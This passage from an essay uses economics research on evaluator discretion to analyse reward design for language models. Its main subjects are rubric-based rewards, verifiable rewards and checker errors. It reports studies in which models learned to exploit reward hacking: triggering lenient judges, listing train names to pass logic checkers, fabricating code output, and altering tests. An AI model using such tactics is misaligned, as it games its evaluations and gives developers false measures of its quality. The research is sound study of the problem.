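About a quarter of the employees dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors moved to other posts. Dropout was no more common under masking, so it is less likely to have biased the comparison. Masking improved employees' work but had no clear effect on promotion rates, as one would expect when only the evaluator's score counts toward promotion and that score hardly changed.

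A developer could copy this design by sending each answer to one of two evaluators at random, or by choosing a rubric's criteria at random. This would work even if the model did not know about the random choice. A trait that pleases only one evaluator would receive half as much extra reward on average, so training would reinforce it less. But a trait that pleases both would receive as much as before, so if most raters like being agreed with, choosing among them at random would not discourage agreement.

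### When managers overrule a test

Unlike masking, which changes the behaviour of the people under evaluation, a rule restricts the evaluator. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how hiring managers used their freedom at 15 firms that had introduced a job test. The jobs were simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

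The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and firms had paid for weeks of training, so turnover was expensive. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 26% longer. Managers kept their discretion throughout, so the gain came from better information, not from a rule.

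Managers may have overruled the test because they had noticed something it didn't measure, such as unusual motivation in an interview. If so, their exceptions should have turned out well. Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

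Managers who made more exceptions tended to make worse hires. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed in the job for about 6% less time, after controlling for the size and ratings of the applicant groups. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

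A manager might have had good reason to make exceptions if the green applicants in a group were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens stayed roughly 14% longer, and yellows 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise.

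Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour, which they could measure for about a quarter of hires. They therefore had no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

A larger difficulty is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The main result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely, but some doubt remains. The researchers also did not control why some managers made exceptions more often than others, whereas the evaluators in China were chosen at random.

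The study did not include a trial in which firms banned exceptions, so it does not measure what a strict rule would achieve. A manager can have useful information and still be biased, so banning every exception could prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the number of exceptions as a compromise, but they warn that restrictions could demoralize managers.

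The result may not extend far beyond simple jobs that people do alone. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes or to choose someone they would work well with. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that human judgment can be useful in more skilled settings. In one study, reviewers of scientific proposals provided information that CVs and other quantitative measures did not.

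### What is lost by excluding people or facts

In science, the people best able to judge a proposal often have an interest in its field. Excluding them would apply Milgrom and Roberts' remedy of limiting participation in decisions, but would probably also lose some expertise. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examines this tradeoff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists review applications for research grants. Li finds that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

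Li treats a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer has cited the applicant's work. Related applicants may win more grants simply because their proposals are better, so a higher success rate would prove little. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compares applicants who have the same number of related reviewers but differ in how many of them are permanent. It is evidence of bias if proposals of equal quality are more likely to be funded when more of the related reviewers are permanent, and evidence of expertise if funding decisions also track quality more closely.

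This requires measuring the quality of rejected proposals too. Li matches application titles with the applicants' later publications, which can show what became of an idea even if the NIH did not fund it.

The bias was modest in an early version of the study, where each additional related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3%, according to Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*. Related reviewers were also slightly better at predicting which work would later attract citations, according to the American Economic Association's account of the published study. Li concludes that the benefit of expertise weakly outweighs the harm from bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could lower the quality of NIH-funded research.

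The qualifier "weakly" is needed because a different measure of quality could reverse the result. Citations partly reflect who knows whom in a field, so they may make insiders' judgment look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out how people react to bias. Li told Love that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. The Chinese experiment offers slight support for this, since masked employees were 2.4 percentage points more likely to believe that hard work is rewarded.

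An organization can instead keep the evaluator and withhold some facts from them. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service removed names from candidates' résumés. Firms could choose whether to take part. The experiment randomly assigned participating firms to receive résumés with or without names.

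Participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when résumés were anonymous, even though hiding the names kept employers from discriminating based on them.

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the firms chose to join. If the volunteers were mostly employers who already treated minority candidates well, anonymity had little discrimination to prevent and mainly stopped them from making allowances for them. The second is that names had softened the effect of bad signals. For example, a recruiter might read less into a long gap between jobs if the name suggests that the candidate has faced discrimination, and removing the name takes away that reason to discount the gap.

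Random assignment makes the comparison reliable for the firms that took part. The comparison is a poor guide to what compulsory anonymity would do, because the employers most likely to discriminate may have stayed out of the programme. Removing names could still help at those firms.

A developer who withholds information from a rater can run into the same problem. If a user mentions that she is a doctor, the rater may favour an answer that agrees with her. Removing the remark protects against this bias but makes the rater worse at judging whether a brief technical answer suits her.

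### Influence, bias and poor judgment

Evidence of influence activity has to show that people behave differently when they gain less from influence. De Janvry and colleagues could show this because they changed only what employees knew about their evaluator. In one case, they could also separate influence from favouritism. In the revealed scheme, evaluators gave employees from their own home county 0.19 points more than other employees. An evaluator who preferred people from home would do this whether or not the employee knew his role. But the advantage disappeared in the masked scheme, which suggests that it came from employees who found it easier to win over someone from home, rather than from favouritism.

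The hiring study cannot separate influence from a manager's own bias or mistakes. A manager may have hired a yellow applicant because she was charming in the interview, because he liked people of her background, or because he trusted his own judgment too much. Only the charm would be influence, and Hoffman and colleagues interpret the exceptions as bias or mistakes. Li's reviewers could favour their own field without any lobbying by applicants, and the French candidates were not trying to sway employers with their names. These findings concern how well evaluators use their freedom and information, so they can justify a rule, or count against one, even where nobody is trying to influence anyone.

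The distinction between influence and bias matters less in training than in a firm. A scientist cannot easily change fields to suit a grant reviewer, so the reviewer's bias mostly affects who gets the money. In training, a similar bias can change how a model behaves, even if the model does not try to persuade anyone.

Whether a rule corrects such a bias depends on how well its criteria work compared with the judgment they replace. The job test did well in simple work such as data entry, where firms could count the days a worker stayed. The qualities of a good research proposal are much harder to write down in advance, and many of the answers that raters judge are more like research proposals than data entry.

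## Fixed rubrics as limits on the evaluator's discretion

A rubric replaces one broad judgment of an answer with narrower ones, each with a weight fixed in advance. The evaluator, usually a model judge, then cannot reward an answer for being agreeable or impressive unless a criterion gives points for that.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

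R = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

An answer therefore earns points for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding faults, and R runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A rubric might contain these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
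|---|---|
| Tells her to have a doctor see the baby today, and explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | 10 |
| Names warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 |
| Advises her to keep offering feeds | 3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby this young | −7 |

A long answer explains why fever is more dangerous at this age, names the warning signs, recommends regular feeds and doesn't mention ibuprofen. But it never tells her to see a doctor, so it meets only half of the first criterion. A strict judge gives no points for that criterion and scores the answer (5 + 3 + 7) / 25, or 0.60. A judge who counts the criterion as met scores it 1.00.

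A short answer that only tells her to take the baby to a doctor today and explains why earns (10 + 7) / 25, or 0.68. This is the better answer for the parent, but it scores higher only if the judge is strict. Even half credit for the half-met criterion would put the long answer ahead, at 0.80.

The people who write the criteria also have discretion. If the first criterion in this rubric had a weight of 6, the long answer would win by 0.71 to 0.62 even with a strict judge, because the warning signs and the feeding advice would together outweigh the referral. *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for legal and financial questions, limits this discretion with rules for the experts who write its criteria. Each criterion must test exactly one aspect, so the first criterion above would have to be split in two. Experts agreed on the validity of the rubrics 93.9% of the time, though they can agree that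 the listed criteria are valid and still overlook a missing one.

Vague criteria require more discretion from the evaluator. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of judgments about critical analysis, such as whether an answer assesses a study's limitations well, compared with 21.5% overall. The rate was 14 to 15% for criteria about listing things or depth of detail.

Finally, the formula combines the verdicts mechanically, but a developer can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. The judge then decides how much a missed referral matters relative to good feeding advice.

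### From instructions for raters to rewards

Rubrics for training grew out of the written instructions that developers give to raters. Raters fill gaps in these instructions with their own preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some raters favoured answers that sent users who mentioned self-harm to a US telephone hotline, which would not have helped people outside the US.

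An earlier system, Sparrow, divided its instructions into separate rules and used a model trained on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to detect violations. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers under written principles, so the method needs fewer human judgments. But a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer leaves the model "a large amount of discretion" over what is harmful, as Mu and colleagues put it.

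Mu and colleagues replaced such principles with narrow yes-or-no statements, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer.
2. Written rules define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.
3. The researchers generate sample answers of each grade and fit weights to the statements so that the total reward ranks the samples in the order the rules prescribe.
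4. During training, the weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model.

The fitted weights follow the policy's ranking rather than a judge's preferences. This matters because weights fitted to a judge's own comparisons ended up rewarding sycophancy in the experiment with Claude's constitution and the model Gemma.

The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The method needed a capable judge. The smallest judge was right about 44% of the time on answers the researchers labelled by hand, and the largest was right about 94% of the time.

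A policy on refusals can specify good behaviour in some detail, but a good answer to an open medical question is harder to specify. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on scores based on these criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10.

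In the best version overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Taking this discretion away with a weighted sum did not improve the results. One generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than lists written for each prompt.

Some of the gain comes from the reference answer and not from the criteria. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues obtained these scores:

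| What the judge used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a list of criteria were about equally useful alone and worked best together. The reference answer mattered even more in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026). On the five questions where grades differed meaningfully between writers, judges who had the official answer separated good work from bad about as well without the criteria as with them. This suggests that rubrics restrain judges most when somebody already knows the right answer.

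Researchers have since applied rubric rewards beyond medicine and science. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers systems that use tools and systems that work with images or audio. Some of these methods use the same principles for every prompt, some write criteria for each prompt, and some revise the criteria as the model learns.

### How training exploits the judge

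Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against a judge that sometimes misapplies the rubric. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave verdicts that matched a reference panel's on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the panel on about 92% in both fields but cost much more to run.

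The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training. It is an imperfect standard, since its unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human experts on a separate set of answers. The weak judge scored about 75 and the strong one about 80.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

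| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% error rate applies only to the weak judge's new credits, not to everything it credited. According to the panel, most of what the model was learning to get credit for late in training was not in its answers. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

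On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its own. The weak judge's rewards kept climbing, so a developer watching only those rewards would have seen no problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and used language models to classify the judges' mistakes:

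- In 36.0% of cases the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, as the lenient judge did in the fever example.
- In 34.6% the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the required explanation.
- In 29.4% the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model seems to have produced more answers that triggered the judge's existing kinds of mistakes, rather than new kinds. Dividing compound criteria into parts might therefore prevent much of the wrongly given credit, but it would not help with the other types.

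Judges can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to the criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and reproduced reward hacking under controlled conditions.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

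Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model higher only for completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. It rated the model lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and overall quality (1.02), and much lower for conciseness (2.91). The model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on things the answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of safety disclaimers that the answers supplied rose from 26% to 60%. Like the employee's certificates, the disclaimers earn credit whether or not the work improves.

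In this comparison, the judges without a rubric still had instructions to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. The instruction is reasonable, but it favours the untrained model, so the 78.4% partly reflects the researchers' own view of what makes a good answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine with a different test. Rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it had trained on. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. When a parent wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

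The paper attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum, in which easy points can make up for a missed decision. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In one version, a group of criteria earned points only if the answer met all of them. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one score. These versions scored 34.9 and 36.7 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect, so length alone does not explain the fall. Every version still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1.

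Grouping can also remove the score differences that training depends on. If the positive criteria in the fever example formed one group, both answers would fail it and score 0.28, so comparing them would provide no training signal. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group, all the answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers they compared.

The reversal did not occur in every domain. In writing tasks, the rubric-trained model improved on the separate criteria, and judges without a rubric nearly always preferred it. In science, two such judges reached opposite conclusions. Rubrics therefore seem most dangerous where one decision matters far more than the rest of the answer.

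### The multitask objection

Economics offers a general explanation for such results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that paying for one part of a job draws attention away from the parts that are harder to measure. Teachers paid by test scores may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or wear out shared machines.

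In their model, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even one that depends on something useful and measurable. For example, a builder will willingly work 10 hours without a bonus. He divides his time between speed, which the client can measure, and care, which she cannot. Suppose the job's value is the hours spent on speed times the hours spent on care. With a fixed wage, he is happy to follow her request to spend 5 hours on each, and the value is 25. With any bonus for speed, an hour of speed always pays him more than an hour of care, so he spends no time on care and the value is zero.

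This extreme result requires that the two tasks compete fully for the builder's time, that the job be worthless without care, and that the builder do some careful work without a bonus. The last condition has a loose parallel in an untrained model, which may already give appropriate answers before any rubric rewards them. A developer can try to preserve this behavior with a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this restored appropriate answers only when the penalty was so large that the model stopped learning.

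Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI and claim that some distortion is inevitable. They state five axioms:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
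5. When a model can use several tools, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because pairs of tools can interact.

The main theorem uses the first four axioms and also assumes that the model is driven partly by the evaluation and partly by the developer's goals, which it has partly absorbed. If a dimension has weight w for the developer and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, its weight in the model's behaviour is λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the model rather than the developer's goals. If the evaluation does not reward the dimension, its weight is only (1 − λ)w. The theorem concludes that the model puts too little effort into unrewarded dimensions and that total quality falls short of the best possible.

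For example, suppose accuracy and coverage matter equally, the evaluation rewards only coverage, each dimension's quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and all the weights w and r equal 1. With λ = 0.5, the model spends 80% of its effort on coverage instead of the optimal 50%, and total quality is 5% below the maximum. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on coverage, and the shortfall is 23%. The theorem proves that there is a shortfall, but it doesn't prove that the shortfall is large.

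The first and third axioms are hard to dispute, since an answer can be accurate but unclear, and training would be pointless if models did not respond to rewards. The second is weaker than Wang and Huang suggest. A single score equal to accuracy plus coverage satisfies it, because it reduces two dimensions to one number, yet a model that maximized this score would divide its effort perfectly between the two. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that some dimensions earn no reward. Rubrics often fit this assumption, because a fault that no criterion addresses usually doesn't lower the score.

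The fourth axiom fits the experiments only loosely. The medical model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was not dividing a fixed amount of text, since its answers nearly tripled in length. They seem to have become worse partly because they contained more, including more false claims, and not simply because the model shifted effort away from accuracy.

The fifth axiom supports a separate result, that the evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as developers add tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. But a developer doesn't have to check each pair separately if a test of the final result depends on all of them. Wang and Huang reply that a single score can guide behaviour in only one direction, but this is harmless if that direction is right.

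The theorem also compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the model before training. A model can improve in every dimension and still fall short of the ideal, so the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* do not contradict the theorem. The medical models that ended up below their starting points did worse than the theorem predicts.

More practically, Wang and Huang suggest estimating before training how strongly the reward responds to each dimension and comparing this with how much the dimension matters. The edited answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a simple version of this test. They showed in advance that the reward favored naming items and gave very little weight to the most important advice.

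### Whether better rubrics bring discretion back

One reply to the multitask objection is to write criteria for each prompt, so that fewer important qualities go unrewarded. This moves discretion from the judge to the author of the rubric, who decides what to reward before seeing the answer, so the trained model cannot influence that decision. But the author reads the prompt, and a false belief stated there could affect the criteria. The author might include a point for acknowledging the user's view, which would reward agreement. A correct reference answer should reduce this risk. *RubricArmor* (2026) adds another safeguard by repairing defects in a rubric before training begins, when changes cannot respond to the model being trained.

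Another reply is to add negative criteria. A narrow penalty, such as the one for recommending ibuprofen, leaves the judge little discretion, but nobody can list every mistake in advance. A broader penalty, such as one for any incorrect medical statement, covers far more unexpected mistakes but restores more discretion, because the judge must assess the whole answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a middle course, a rubric in which each group of criteria included a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled all the group's points. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed the reward under the ordinary rubric but lowered it by 5.8 points under the new one. However, training without these conditions lowered the score on the physicians' criteria only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs.

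Developers can also revise a rubric during training, once they see which criteria the model exploits. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, show why this may be necessary. They took 1,000 answers to which a judge had given credit and deleted everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one case, the criterion was to ask where a patient lived, but the judge credited an answer that only mentioned regional differences.

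Their method divides training into stages and keeps the rubric fixed within each stage. Between stages, it gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model being trained often fails, but an optional criterion can never outweigh an essential one of the same type. A language model also proposes clearer wording between stages, based on the trained model's recent answers. The new wording must preserve the original meaning and improve agreement with a separate panel of judges.

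On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with known answers, this method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary training with an unchanging judge. Not all of the gain comes from revising the rubric, because the method also checked each answer's content more strictly. When Fan and Yoon kept these checks but froze the rubric, scores fell by 3.2 points on the harder part of HealthBench and by 4.4 points on a dental test.

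They also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start, and it achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 21% on the dental test. They infer that the sequence of revisions matters because the model needs different corrections at different times. This inference is tentative, because the new model did worse on HealthBench than one trained on the original rubric in the ordinary way, and each result comes from a single training run.

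Revising the rubric brings back the evaluator's discretion and lets the trained model influence the standard, which a fixed rubric prevents. The proposed wording responds to the model's own answers, so the standard could drift towards what the model already does. Shan and Shao warn of such feedback loops. *MetaRubric* limits revision much as a firm might let managers change the promotion criteria only at set times and with outside approval. These limits depend on the separate panel, since a mistake that the panel shares with the training judge could pass into the new rubric.

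## Verifiable rewards: evaluation with no discretion

A judge that applies a rubric still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. When a task has a definite outcome, a developer can leave that decision to a program. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, run the model's code against tests, or check a mathematical proof step by step. The result is a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

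*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such programs make. It traces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to the training recipe for the open model Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

Verifiable rewards are the furthest one can take Milgrom's advice to replace discretion with rules. Once someone has written the checker, nobody's opinion affects the score of a particular answer. As with a rubric, people still use judgment beforehand, when they choose the problems, write the answer key and decide what counts as a match, such as whether "0.5" matches "1/2".

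A common way to train on these scores is to compare several answers to the same problem. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely.

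### Persuading an evaluator and exploiting a rule

Neither flattery nor a model's assurance that it has checked its work twice affects a program that compares two numbers. In an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Srivastava and Aggarwal go further, saying that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

This is right about persuasion, which works by changing what an evaluator believes. But a model can also exploit a gap in a rule by producing something that satisfies the rule as written but not its purpose. Salespeople paid for each signed contract have no evaluator to flatter, but they can still sign up customers who will cancel within a month.

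Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a case of this in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, states which of them go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker accepts any rule that sorts these trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. This list passes because it sorts the given trains correctly, but it is useless for any other train.

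To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and left everything else unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 Nano gave answers that failed this test on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Mini at its highest reasoning effort on 59, and the full GPT-5 on one. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that had probably not trained on verifiable rewards never gave such answers.

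The comparison between models is weak evidence about the cause, since Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models that did train on verifiable rewards also produced no such answers. A later version with more of this training, OLMo 3.1, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles.

A training experiment by Helff and colleagues is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward kept climbing after about step 250, but the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end the two differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. With a checker that renamed the trains before testing the rule, the difference stayed near zero. The gap in the original checker therefore caused the behaviour, at least in this model and this kind of puzzle, and a better checker removed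 it without restoring anyone's discretion.

In some coding tasks, a model can also alter the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe one such environment, in which two of eight models learned to do this during training. A stricter rule would not help, so the developer has to deny the model access to the checker, much as Milgrom and Roberts would limit employees' access to a decision maker.

### How random errors weaken the signal

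A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7, where a perfect checker would give 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

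Training responds to differences between answers, so J measures how much of the learning signal is left. A checker that tossed a coin would get both error rates at 50% and a J of zero.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which correct answers become more common if J is positive and less common if it is negative. As long as J is positive, errors slow the training but don't change where it ends. Random errors favour no particular kind of wrong answer, so correct answers still earn more reward over many samples.

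The signal shrinks to exactly 0.7 only if training subtracts the group's average and does nothing else. If training also divides by the standard deviation and half of the model's answers are correct, the difference between correct and wrong answers is 1.41 with the faulty checker and 2 with a perfect one, so about 70% of the signal remains. If only 10% are correct, the figures are 1.86 and 3.33, and about 56% remains. The same error rates therefore weaken the signal more on problems that the model rarely solves.

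Experiments agree with the theory on the direction of learning but less well on where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J. But Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when trained without errors. Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so errors that only slow learning can still lower the final score.

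Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters reversed 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

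### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Many real errors are not random, because they depend on something in the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in a perfect checker for sums with decimals. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". In another, the word was "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final shares of correct answers:

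| Checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Also accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" case, the model learned to open with that word and still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned a 1. The false-positive rate was then close to 100% and J was close to zero, so the model plateaued before it could add reliably.

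With "python", the model started writing what looked like code and making up the output. This earned full reward and replaced the step-by-step working that had produced correct answers, so accuracy collapsed.

The formula for J cannot explain this collapse. If a checker's only errors are false positives, J never falls below zero, so the formula predicts that learning stalls at worst. The formula treats all wrong answers alike, but training here reinforced one particular kind. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is not yet a theory of errors that a model can exploit, as there is for random errors.

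Egashira and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They measured how common each of many planted phrases was before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse when they went with worse answers and to a plateau when they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually faded. This test requires a correct checker, which a developer often doesn't have.

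A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee a good training result. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and training plateaued. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side, the checker made fewer errors but training ended with a worse result. They suggest that the one-sided range led the model to systematically over- or underestimate.

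False negatives usually did less harm, because a model can avoid them by giving a correct answer in another form. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept learning. But if a checker rejects correct answers to a whole class of questions, whatever their form, the model learns nothing about that class.

Using a correct checker in one training step out of ten was enough to keep progress from plateauing, though it was still delayed. Preventing collapse required the correct checker in every second step. Even then, the model mostly kept the planted habit and combined it with correct working.

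An exploitable false positive resembles a rater's weakness for flattery, since both reward a feature of the answer unrelated to its quality. Random error is more like the noise that organizations add to a channel in Gibbons's account.

### How often checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it compares and on who built it.

Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers, probably because a correct answer in words can take many more forms than a number. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The rejection rate also depends on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers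 accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

Test suites tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because they try a program on only a few inputs. A sorting program that drops repeated numbers will pass if no test contains a repeat. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, a repeated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests doesn't always solve the problem. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

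A weak test suite doesn't always spoil training. The original tests for a set of short Python exercises accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected, though only about half of those accepted programs were wrong on inspection. Training on the weaker tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems. The errors didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weaker tests.

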